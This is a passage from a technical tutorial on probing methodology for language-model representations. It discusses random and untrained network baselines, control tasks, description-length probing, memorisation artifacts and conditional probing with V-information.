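The random encoders did best on tasks that depended mostly on which words were present and fell behind on tasks that depended on word order. Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power of these systems comes from the word vectors. They also quote Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who developed random features for machine learning and offered two readings of such a success. Either random features are powerful, or "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it." The second reading is often more useful to someone choosing a probing task.

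### Untrained LSTMs with many labels and with few

Whether an untrained network scores well can depend on how much labelled data the probe gets. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, compared an untrained LSTM with LSTMs trained on four tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, predicting the next sentence (skip-thought) and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). They kept the architecture and the kind of text the same and varied the amount of training text from 1 million to 63 million sentences (at most 5 million for translation).

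Unlike Conneau and colleagues, they also left the untrained network's word vectors random. They drew its weights from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1. A second random network gave nearly the same results.

The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. For each word in *Wall Street Journal* text, it predicted either the part of speech, from 45 tags, or the CCG supertag, from 1,327. A supertag is a much finer label that describes how a word can combine with the phrases around it. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them and on 1%, which is a few hundred sentences. As a further baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

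| Task | Labels used | Most-frequent-tag rule | Untrained, layer 0 | Untrained, layer 1 | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | All | 71.6 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

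When the probes were trained on all the labels, the untrained network scored only about 3 points below the best language model on part of speech and 8 below on supertags, though the language model's error rate was half as high on both tasks. But a researcher who compared the untrained network only with the most-frequent-tag rule would have concluded that it makes context accessible, because it scored nearly 14 points higher than the rule on supertags.

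With 1% of the labels, the best language model lost about 2 points on part-of-speech tagging, while the untrained network lost 19. The untrained network then scored below both the rule and a probe on its own random input embeddings. With so few examples, the information the random layer mixed in from neighbouring words seems to have acted as noise.

Some comparisons reversed when the probe had fewer labels. With all the labels, the untrained network's first layer beat every contextual layer of the autoencoders, the best of which scored 93.1 on part of speech. With 1% of the labels, the best autoencoder layer scored 82.3, almost 8 points above the untrained network. Any claim about whether a certain kind of training adds anything therefore needs to include the number of labels the probe had.

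The first layer was better than the second for part of speech both with and without training. In the untrained network, the gap was about 3 points. Earlier work had found the same difference in translation models. Because the architecture alone can produce this difference, it does not by itself show that training puts simple grammar in the lower layer.

### Memorising combinations of words

Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe on the untrained network memorises word combinations from its training data. If a hidden state reveals the word and its neighbours, a large probe with many labelled examples can learn that "blind" is a verb after "can" and an adjective after "is", and do the same for the other combinations.

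This would explain why the amount of labelled data matters so much. With random embeddings, "can" and "could" have unrelated vectors, so an example with "can blind" does not help the probe label "could blind". The probe has to see each combination, or at least each of its words, in the labelled data. A trained network gives "can" and "could" similar vectors, so a few examples cover both.

Zhang and Bowman tested whether the hidden states contained the necessary information by training probes to take the hidden state at one word and identify the word a fixed number of positions away. The candidates were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probes did better on untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. In both kinds of network, they did better on immediate neighbours when using the first layer, and tended to do better on words further away when using the second. The pattern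 continued with four untrained layers, as each layer spread its information over a wider stretch of the sentence.

The experiment shows that the probe could have memorised combinations of a word and its neighbours, but not that it did. A more direct test would split the test words by whether the same combination occurs in the probe's training data. If the probe memorises, the untrained network's lead over the most-frequent-tag rule should come mostly from combinations that occur in that data.

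Zhang and Bowman also conclude that probes on trained networks can't be relying only on the identity of neighbouring words, because those words are harder to recover from trained networks than from untrained ones, while tags are easier to predict. The argument is sound, but a trained network could still encode a rougher description of each neighbour, such as "some auxiliary verb", from which the probe works out the tag. Kunz and Kuhlmann later raised this possibility for BERT, and measuring how well probes recover exact words does not test for it.

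The gap with few labels could also come from the trained embeddings, the trained layers or both, because the untrained network had neither. With 1% of the labels, a probe on the language model's input embeddings scored 89.7 on part of speech, compared with 79.1 for one on random input embeddings. So about half of the 20-point gap between the contextual layers was already present in the input embeddings. With all the labels, the two kinds of input embedding scored almost the same, at 90.6 and 90.2. Zhang and Bowman did not test trained embeddings under random layers, which would have shown how much the trained layers added.

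These numbers are another reason to suspect that the random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept BERT's trained embeddings. If their embeddings had been random too, the networks should have scored well below BERT's early layers with only 500 sentences, as the LSTM did with few labels. However, a transformer with a linear probe may behave differently from an LSTM with an MLP.

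### What random transformers can compute

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much a transformer can do if its layers stay random. They froze the layers of small two-layer transformers and trained only the input embeddings, including the position vectors, and the output matrix that turns the last vector into a prediction. The table gives median test accuracy over ten random networks, each using vectors of 1,024 numbers.

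| Task | Embeddings and output matrix trained | Only the output matrix trained |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Finding the value that followed a marker earlier in the text | 100.0 | 17.7 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 27.3 |
| Judging whether parentheses balance | 100.0 | 92.3 |

The first column shows that random layers already perform useful computations when given suitable inputs. Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embeddings steer the network's activity into a few directions in which the random layers happen to compute what the task needs. The method needs large vectors. With vectors of 16 numbers, it scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained network of that size scored 97.2%. It also worked poorly for tasks that don't fit into a few directions. In modeling the language of simple stories, for example, a random transformer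 with vectors of 512 numbers did only about as well as a fully trained one with vectors of 32.

The second column is much closer to probing, because training only the output matrix amounts to training a linear probe on the last layer. Its scores are far lower. On modular addition, this readout memorised 47.9% of its training examples but got only 0.4% of the test examples right, which is no better than guessing among 199 answers.

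The perfect scores therefore do not explain why probes on untrained networks succeed, since a probe has no control over the inputs. The usual partly randomised network also lacks embeddings fitted to its random layers, because its embeddings were trained with other layers. But the results do rule out a baseline that freezes random layers and trains the embeddings for the task. Such a network can learn the task through its embeddings, so its score no longer indicates what is possible without training.

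The 92.3% accuracy on parentheses may come from a simple shortcut, even though the task has a formal definition. Many unbalanced sequences can be detected by counting the opening and closing parentheses, and a random network that averages its inputs preserves the proportions of the two.

### A shared direction in untrained transformers

Untrained transformers also have a systematic bias that comes from their architecture. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave random inputs to untrained transformers and compared the vectors at the last position. In a twelve-layer GPT-2-style network, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.46, whereas unrelated directions would give an average near 0. Removing the attention modules lowered it to 0.25, and removing the MLPs instead lowered it to about 0.

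The cause is the MLPs' activation functions, which mostly pass on positive numbers and suppress negative ones, so their outputs are positive on average, whatever the input. The next random matrix maps this shared positive part to a fixed direction, which depends on the random seed.

Attention then strengthens the effect by averaging. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and that any two have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The averages of $T$ such vectors from two separate texts have a cosine similarity of

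$$\frac{\rho}{\frac{1}{T}\left(1+(T-1)\rho\right)}=\frac{T}{T+\frac{1}{\rho}-1}.$$

Averaging keeps what the vectors share and cancels much of what distinguishes them. Li and colleagues show that in a simplified MLP with no running total, the similarity $\rho$ is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, after one layer. Averaging over 128 positions then raises the similarity to 0.98. Real transformers contract far less because the running total preserves each token's vector.

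If every vector contains the same added component $c$, a linear probe's output changes by the constant $Wc$, which the probe can cancel by adjusting $b$. The shared component therefore neither adds nor removes information about tags or sentiment. However, it makes the differences between inputs small compared with the vectors themselves, so subtracting the mean and rescaling matter more for an untrained network than one might assume. Methods that compare vectors by cosine similarity do not correct for the shared component, and could make an untrained network seem to represent all texts almost identically.

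Li and colleagues also show that when attention in a decoder averages the first $i$ tokens equally, the variance of its output shrinks in proportion to $1/i$. The size of the output therefore indicates roughly how far into the text a token is, even in a network without position vectors. Later non-linear steps could make this information available to a linear probe. English subjects tend to come early, so an untrained decoder has a cue for identifying them that input embeddings without position vectors lack.

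The strength of the bias varies with the architecture. Li and colleagues measured it partly by the share of random inputs for which an untrained network predicts its most common next token. This share was 2.6% to 6.75% in small GPT-2-style networks but under 0.1%, only just above chance, in LLaMA-style networks of the same size. They also found that a faint trace of the initial bias survives training, enough to match a trained model to its random seed. None of these experiments used real sentences or linguistic labels, so they don't show how much the bias raises or lowers a probe's score.

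## When the untrained network matches the trained one

Suppose a linear probe tags the part of speech of 96% of held-out words correctly, both on a trained network and on the same architecture with random layers. The score is then no evidence that training made part of speech accessible. But training may have reduced the number of labelled examples the probe needs, which the score can miss if both probes are trained on a million labels. The untrained network might keep a detailed record of each word and its neighbours, from which a probe needs a great many examples to learn the tags. The trained network might put the verbs on one side of a plane, so that a few dozen examples are enough.

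A tie is therefore a reason to measure something besides final accuracy. One option is how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels. Another is how much data, or how complex a probe, is needed to learn the real labels.

### Arbitrary tags for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task to find out how much of a probe's score could come from memorising words. In their part-of-speech version, each word has an arbitrary tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "blind" might be tagged as a preposition both in "love is blind" and in "greed can blind love". They drew the arbitrary tags in proportions matching those of the real tags, so that label frequencies would be similar in the two tasks.

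Nothing about English predicts these labels, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real tags minus its score on these labels.

Control tasks must be adapted somewhat for other properties. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word attaches to in a sentence's parse tree. A fixed answer such as "the ninth word" would not work in short sentences, so their control task gave each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

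The untrained baseline was a random BiLSTM that read ELMo's trained word vectors, so only part of the network was random. The table compares it with ELMo's two contextual layers on part-of-speech tagging. The MLP probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Some of the control scores are the published accuracy minus the published selectivity.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
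|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random BiLSTM | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Random BiLSTM | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are about as accurate as probes on the random network. The linear probe is 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo, and the MLP is 0.1 points less accurate. But the linear probe's selectivity is 10.8 points higher on ELMo. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer can't rely on word identity as much as probes on the random network can, so they must reach similar accuracy by using something that ELMo learned.

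That is a reasonable inference, but nearly all of the 10.8 points come from the arbitrary tags. The second layer makes it harder to tell which word a vector came from, but the real tags stay about as easy to predict. This could happen if the layer moved words with the same tag closer together. Selectivity therefore distinguishes the trained layer from the random one even though their accuracies tie, but it does not show that training made part of speech more accessible.

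The contrast was clearer for parse trees, where the networks differed in accuracy. With the simplest probe, the random network scored 79.9, compared with 89.7 for ELMo's first layer and 84.5 for its second. The random network's selectivity was −4.3, meaning the probe predicted arbitrary attachments more accurately than real ones.

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task, which implies that accuracy on that task should depend on the probe and not on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running the same control task on a random model, and accuracy dropped substantially with all three probing methods. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the random network scored higher on the control task, so the effect can go in either direction, probably depending on how well the randomised network preserves word identity. Selectivity is therefore an unreliable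 way to rank different kinds of probe. This matters less when a study uses one probe on two networks, as long as readers understand that the networks contribute to the difference.

### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe learns the labels by treating the probe as a way to compress them. Suppose Alice has the vectors and tags for a set of words, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a tag with a probability of 1 takes no bits and one with a probability of one half takes 1 bit.

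Bob also needs the probe, which Alice would have to send too. Online coding avoids this by having both of them train the same probe as the tags arrive:

1. Alice sends the first block of tags without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They use the same random seed and training method, so they get identical probes.
3. Alice uses this probe to compress the second block.
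4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it for the next block, until Bob has all the tags.

The total, called the online codelength, is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the tags, $t_i$ for the number of tags sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on those tags. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total each time. Nobody has to transmit anything in practice. A researcher trains a probe on each growing portion and adds up its losses on the next block.

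A small example shows how this distinguishes probes that end up equally good. Suppose each of 1,000 words has one of four possible tags. The first 100 tags take 2 bits each, or 200 bits. After 100 examples, a probe on network A gives each correct tag a probability of 0.8, while a probe on network B gives it 0.5, so the next 300 tags take 97 bits for A and 300 for B. After 400 examples, both probes reach 0.9, so the last 600 tags take 91 bits for each. The totals are 388 bits for A and 591 for B.

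Voita and Titov also used a second method, variational coding, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It encodes weights less precisely where precision doesn't matter and removes units the probe doesn't need. With either method, a long code means the labels took a lot of data or a complicated probe to learn.

They first applied this to Hewitt and Liang's control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input embeddings (layer 0), the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the arbitrary ones, which would suggest that the embeddings favour the arbitrary tags. The online code suggested the opposite, because it was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the arbitrary ones (302 kilobits). Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all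 ten.

### Trained and random ELMo

Voita and Titov's random network was a partly randomised ELMo, like the one in Tenney and colleagues' study. The table shows their results for layer 0 and the first contextual layer, with code lengths in kilobits from online coding.

| Task | Accuracy: layer 0 | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: trained | Code: layer 0 | Code: random | Code: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
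| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

On part of speech, the random network's accuracy is only 2.1 points below the trained network's, but its code is 53% longer. Over about 2.07 million labels, the codes average 0.14 and 0.09 bits per word. On coreference, the random network's code is even longer than layer 0's, although its accuracy is slightly higher. A probe can evidently learn to use what the random layers mix in, but it learns more slowly at first and needs enough examples to catch up.

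These figures make accuracy look like a worse measure than it is. The trained network's error rate on part of speech is 2.2% and the random network's is 4.3%, so the random network makes almost twice as many mistakes. With more than 200,000 test labels, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Much of what description length seems to reveal here was already visible in the error rates. The advantage of description length is that it takes the whole learning process into account, so researchers don't have to search for an amount of data at which the networks differ.

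The two coding methods usually agreed. An exception was coreference on ELMo's second layer, where the variational code was longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), but the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65). A small difference in a single code is therefore weak evidence.

Description length and selectivity can also rank the same layers differently. For part of speech, selectivity favours ELMo's second layer, but description length measured with the online code favours the first (192 kilobits versus 216). They differ because selectivity rises when a layer makes words harder to identify, while description length falls when it makes tags easier to learn. Description length is therefore the more direct measure of whether training made a property more accessible.

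### Removing the words a probe could memorise

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that ordinary accuracy works well enough once the test data are harder. They examined 17 datasets and found that test items often repeat training items. In the Penn Treebank part-of-speech data, they counted 97.1% of the test items as solvable by exact memorisation. After they removed such items, a linear probe scored 83.3% on the remaining ones with trained BERT and 24.8% with a fully random BERT.

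The result is striking, but the reported drops imply that BERT was already ahead before any filtering, with the same probes scoring about 97% on BERT and 66% on the random network. The random network also had random embeddings, so some of the gap may come from BERT's trained word vectors rather than its layers.

The filter may also be harsher than Ray Choudhury and Kalra's description, which says that the removed items occur in the training data with only one label. If 97% of the items were like that, giving each word its most frequent tag would score at least 97%, but Zhang and Bowman got 89.9% with that rule on *Wall Street Journal* text. The filter probably removed every item whose word and tag had occurred together in training. In that case, many of the remaining words have a tag they never had in training, and memorising would give wrong answers. The filtered scores are good evidence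 that the probe on the random network relied on memorising, but a poor estimate of the gap between the networks on ordinary text.

One near-tie remained after filtering. A linear probe judging whether two words were directly linked in the parse tree scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the random network. With an MLP, the scores were 86.7% and 80.1%. The linear probe received the average of the two words' vectors, so it could only add up a separate contribution from each word and could not test how the words fit together. That limitation alone could have produced the near-tie.

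Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description length is needed for simple probes and large datasets. They cite a standard approximation in which the length of the code for a model depends only on its number of parameters and the number of examples, which would be the same for both networks. But the total description length also depends on how well the probe fits the labels, which varies with the vectors. The approximation also applies to large samples, whereas much of the difference between networks comes from the small early blocks.

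### The context-only hypothesis

Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection applies even when the trained network outperforms the untrained one. They ask researchers to rule out what they call the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. On this view, a contextual vector might be a compressed record of the few words around a token, and the probe might learn the grammar from its own labelled examples.

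BERT's representations do record nearby words. At the best layer for each, the probes recovered the next word 62% of the time, the previous word 51%, words two positions away 24% and words three positions away 15%. From layer 0, the scores were between 6% and 12%. The probes had to choose among 8,282 words after only 43,124 training examples. These scores probably understate how useful the record is, because a probe that confuses "can" with "could" still has enough information to tag "blind" as a verb.

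None of the usual checks rules this out. Input embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words, so a vector that records those words would beat them. Control tasks give each word a label that doesn't depend on its neighbours, so selectivity can't show whether a probe uses them. A vector that records the neighbours clearly and the word itself poorly could produce high selectivity, which Barez and colleagues describe as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. A randomised network is a stronger baseline because its vectors contain information about neighbouring words, but a trained network may beat it by compressing the same words more cleanly or by keeping the more useful ones.

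Limiting a probe's size and training data does not show whether it reads grammar from the network or learns the grammar itself. The usual argument is that a small probe with little data is too weak to learn grammar, so the grammar must already be in the network. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for a proof that some probe is too weak to learn some task and found none. They also tested the argument on BERT. If the sixth layer held syntax in a form that a probe could read directly, its lead over layer 0 should grow as the probe gets weaker. Instead, the lead nearly vanished when they reduced the probe to a few hidden units, and layer 0 was ahead when they used few training examples.

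They also found that joining ELMo's word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, let it beat ELMo's first contextual layer with up to 2,048 training examples. The original word vector never beat that layer. With all the data, the copy made almost no difference (72.7% without it and 72.9% with it). How fast a probe learns therefore depends partly on the size of the vector. Description length has the same weakness. This weakness does not affect comparisons between two networks of the same architecture.

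The hypothesis also offers another explanation for the well-known pattern that probes do best on part of speech in early layers and on sentence structure in middle layers. Early layers encode a word's immediate neighbours most clearly, and these matter most for part of speech. Middle layers encode more information about words further away, which matter more for structure.

### How far the objection reaches

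Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments with weak probes are less damaging than they first appear. They noticed that probes on layer 0 learned the easiest relations first, such as the link between "the" and its noun, because common words are easy to recognise there. An early lead for layer 0 may reflect these easy cases rather than a lack of structure in layer 6. The experiments also had no randomised network. When Zhang and Bowman compared trained and untrained networks, using less labelled data widened the trained network's lead.

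The hypothesis is also hard to state in a way that is both plausible and a real alternative to the claim that the vectors contain linguistic information. In Zhang and Bowman's study, the untrained networks had the more exact record of the neighbours, so a more exact record can't explain the trained networks' lead. A coarser record, such as "the previous word is an auxiliary verb", could explain it, but that is already a grammatical description of the neighbour. Vectors that hold such a record contain some linguistic information, though perhaps nothing like a parse tree.

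Invented words provide a more direct test. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes to recover parse trees from ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences with pseudowords in place of many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The pseudowords had suitable endings, but a probe can't have memorised combinations that include them. Averaged across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, one probe found 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links than on ordinary sentences, so it had relied partly on word meaning. But with BERT it still found 20.4 points more than a baseline of fastText vectors and word positions.

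Memorised combinations of content words can't easily explain that lead, but a record of nearby function words and endings could still explain much of it, because "the" and "-ed" remained in the sentences. The results also varied with the probe. With a second probe, which predicts how far apart two words are in the tree, BERT kept only about half of its small lead over a baseline that ignores the words, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than simply linking each word to the next. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what the models have learned, since the probes may have worked poorly on unfamiliar words. They did not test a randomised network.

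*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that syntactic probes become less accurate as related words get further apart and as they sit deeper in the syntax tree, while the words' predictability has little effect. Accuracy would fall with distance if the network only kept a record of nearby words, but it would also fall if the network computed sentence structure, because long links would be harder to compute. Tenney and colleagues' study is still better evidence against a purely local record, because ELMo outperformed baselines with one or two neighbours on distant words. This result does not rule out a record that includes more distant words.

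Kunz and Kuhlmann are right that probe scores cannot establish that a network contains a parse tree or any other particular structure. The scores can still support the more modest claim that training made a property easier for a specified probe to learn. This claim doesn't depend on whether the probe reads grammar from the network or learns it from useful features, and Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that probes can measure this kind of ease. It also implies less about the network's behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared models' scores on three syntax probes with their performance on tests of grammar and found almost no relation, even for subject–verb agreement.

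### What to do with a tie

Before interpreting a tie, a researcher should check that the study could have detected a meaningful difference, as in the test against many random networks. If it could, these steps help to find out what the tie hides:

1. Vary the amount of probe data. Train on portions that double from about 0.1% of the labels to all of them, and plot the trained network, the partly randomised network and the input embeddings together. Small samples give erratic scores, so repeat each point with several random draws. Show the whole curve, because someone who tries enough sample sizes may find one where the trained network wins by luck.

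2. Simplify the probe. Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their MLP from 1,000 units to 10, which raised its selectivity on ELMo's first layer from 4.5 to 16.6 and cost 0.1 points of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help reliably. But the simpler probe must still be able to express the property. For a relation between two words, it should receive both vectors separately and have some way to combine them.

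3. Hold out words. Score the test words that never occur in the probe's training data separately from the familiar ones. If the property depends on context, do the same for familiar words in new combinations with their neighbours. Pseudowords are a harder version of this test.

4. Report description length or selectivity for every network. Description length is the better choice for deciding whether training made the property easier to learn, and online coding can reuse the probes from the first step. Selectivity shows how much a probe could gain by memorising words. For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values and reports the share of the resulting error that the real probe removes, which is 1 minus the real error divided by the shuffled error. *Excess Separability* pairs its random-label control with the strongest classifier it can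 build from surface features, a sensible addition because random labels can't reveal that such features predict the real ones.

If probe results differ between the trained and untrained networks, the claim should state the conditions under which they differ. "With 1% of the labels, a linear probe tags words more accurately on the trained layers than on random ones" is a valid finding even if the gap closes with more data. A difference in selectivity alone supports only the claim that word identity is less accessible relative to the tag in the trained layers.

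If the tie persists through all four steps, the researcher should claim only that part of speech is accessible at this layer and that these probes gave no evidence that training the layers made it more accessible. Training the embeddings may still have contributed, and a comparison with a fully untrained network would show whether it did.

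## Conditional probing: measuring what a layer adds to a baseline

Every comparison so far subtracts a baseline's score from the representation's score. If a layer has lost information that the baseline had, that loss lowers the difference and can hide what the layer added. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both the baseline and the layer.

### Where subtraction fails

Suppose there are only two equally common tags, noun and verb. For 90% of tokens, the word alone determines the tag. The other 10% are words like "record", which in this example are equally often nouns and verbs. Imagine a layer that encodes the tag of these ambiguous tokens and gives the probe no information about the rest.

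Without any input, the uncertainty about a token's tag is 1 bit. A probe on the input embeddings (layer 0) can identify the tag for 90% of tokens and has to guess for the others, leaving an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty. A probe on the imagined layer can identify the tag for only 10% of tokens, leaving 0.9 bits. A probe with both inputs gets every tag right.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Information about the tag |
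|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 95% | 0.9 bits |
| The layer | 55% | 0.1 bits |
| Both | 100% | 1.0 bits |

Baselined probing subtracts the first row from the second, which gives −0.8 bits and suggests that the layer adds nothing useful. Conditional probing subtracts the first row from the third, which gives 0.1 bits. This is exactly what the layer adds to the baseline, and it corresponds to the part of the task that depends on context.

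A linear probe can combine the two inputs by adding, for each tag, a score from layer 0 and a score from the layer being probed. If a word is unambiguous, the layer 0 score determines its tag and the other score can be zero. If a word is ambiguous, layer 0 scores its possible tags equally, and the score from the probed layer decides between them.

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives a similar example with a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. The baseline gets 75% of the tags right and the layer gets 25%, so the baselined score is −50 points, while the conditional score is +25 points.

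### The procedure

Hewitt and colleagues define the two measures as

$$\text{baselined} = \text{Perf}(R) - \text{Perf}(B),$$

$$\text{conditional} = \text{Perf}([B;R]) - \text{Perf}([B;0]),$$

where $R$ is the layer's vector, $B$ is the baseline's vector, and $\text{Perf}$ is a probe's score on held-out data. The square brackets mean that two vectors are joined end to end, and $0$ is a vector of zeros as long as $R$. A conditional probing experiment has four steps:

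1. Run the texts through the network and store both $B$ and $R$ for each labelled word.
2. Train a probe on $[B;R]$. For RoBERTa-base, this input has 1,536 numbers, 768 from each vector.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on $[B;0]$.
4. Score both probes on held-out data and subtract the second score from the first.

The zeros only fill the space that $R$ would occupy, so any constant would work, and researchers can also train the second probe on $B$ alone. Every layer shares the same baseline probe, so a study of twelve layers needs thirteen probes. Computing the baselined scores as well takes another twelve probes, which is worthwhile because the difference between the two measures is informative.

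$B$ can also be a representation other than layer 0. If $B$ is the previous layer, the score measures what a single layer adds. If $B$ consists of the embeddings of a word and its neighbours, the score measures what the layer adds beyond the identities of those words. $B$ could also be the vectors from an untrained network, in which case the score measures what the trained layer adds to them.

### V-entropy and conditional V-information

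Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed the theory behind this procedure. They start from a set of predictors that an observer may use, called the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$. In a probing study, $\mathcal{V}$ might be the set of all linear probes. The V-entropy of a label $Y$ given a representation $R$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right],$$

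where $f[r](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ when its input is $r$. As with description length, a correct label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The symbol $\inf$ selects the lowest average cost that any predictor in the family can reach. V-entropy is therefore the uncertainty that remains for the best permitted predictor.

V-information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

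$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R).$$

Xu and colleagues defined it for a single input. Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several, which gives conditional V-information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)}_{\text{baseline alone}} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)}_{\text{baseline and layer}}.$$

In the example with two tags, the first term on the right is 0.1 bits and the second is zero.

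The theory requires that predictors in the family can ignore any of their inputs, a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. A linear probe meets it because its weights on an input can all be zero. An MLP whose first layer is frozen at random weights does not, because that layer mixes $B$ and $R$ before they reach the trainable part of the probe. When the condition holds, conditional V-information can't be negative, because a probe given both inputs can match any probe given only $B$ by ignoring $R$.

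Baselined probing has no such guarantee. It estimates a difference between two V-informations, which we can rewrite by adding and subtracting $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B,R)$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid R).$$

The first term on the right is what the layer adds to the baseline, which is 0.1 bits in the example. The second is what the baseline still adds to the layer, which is 0.9 bits. This is the information that the probe can extract from the baseline but no longer from the layer. A baselined score of zero could therefore mean that the layer offers the same information as the baseline, or that it has gained and lost equal amounts.

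### Why cross-entropy is the natural score

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the correct labels, which is the quantity used to define V-entropy. Training a probe normally minimises this same quantity. A trained probe's cross-entropy on held-out data therefore estimates V-entropy directly, and the differences are in bits.

Researchers can run conditional probing with accuracy instead of cross-entropy, but accuracy changes only when the probe's top guess changes. If adding a layer raises the probability of a correct tag from 0.6 to 0.99, its cross-entropy loss falls from 0.74 to 0.01 bits while accuracy stays the same. However, a few confident mistakes can noticeably change the average cross-entropy, because a correct tag with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 6.6 bits. It makes sense to report both measures.

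For numerical properties such as latitude, the same definition leads to a familiar measure. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, considers a probe that predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Its cross-entropy is then its squared error plus a constant, once the variance is suitably chosen. Dividing conditional V-information by the variance of the target gives

$$R^2_{B,R} - R^2_B,$$

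where $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that a probe explains. If layer 0 explains 40% of the variance in latitude, and layer 0 and a deeper layer together explain 65%, the conditional score is 0.25.

### The probe family as a hypothesis about form

When researchers choose linear probes, they propose that the network's vectors are related to the property through weighted sums. They can propose other relationships by choosing other families of probes. For example, Hewitt and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning that the distance between two words in a parse tree matches the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. Later researchers tried the same idea in curved spaces.

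A more powerful probe family never increases V-entropy, but it can lower a layer's conditional score by extracting more from the baseline. On Leung's negation labels for Gemma, for example, a linear probe got 50% right from pooled embeddings and 100% from layer 8, so layer 8 adds about 1 bit for linear probes. If another family could combine "not" with the adjective directly from the pooled embeddings, the baseline would already supply the whole bit and layer 8 would add nothing. Both results would be correct, because each measures what layer 8 adds for a particular probe family.

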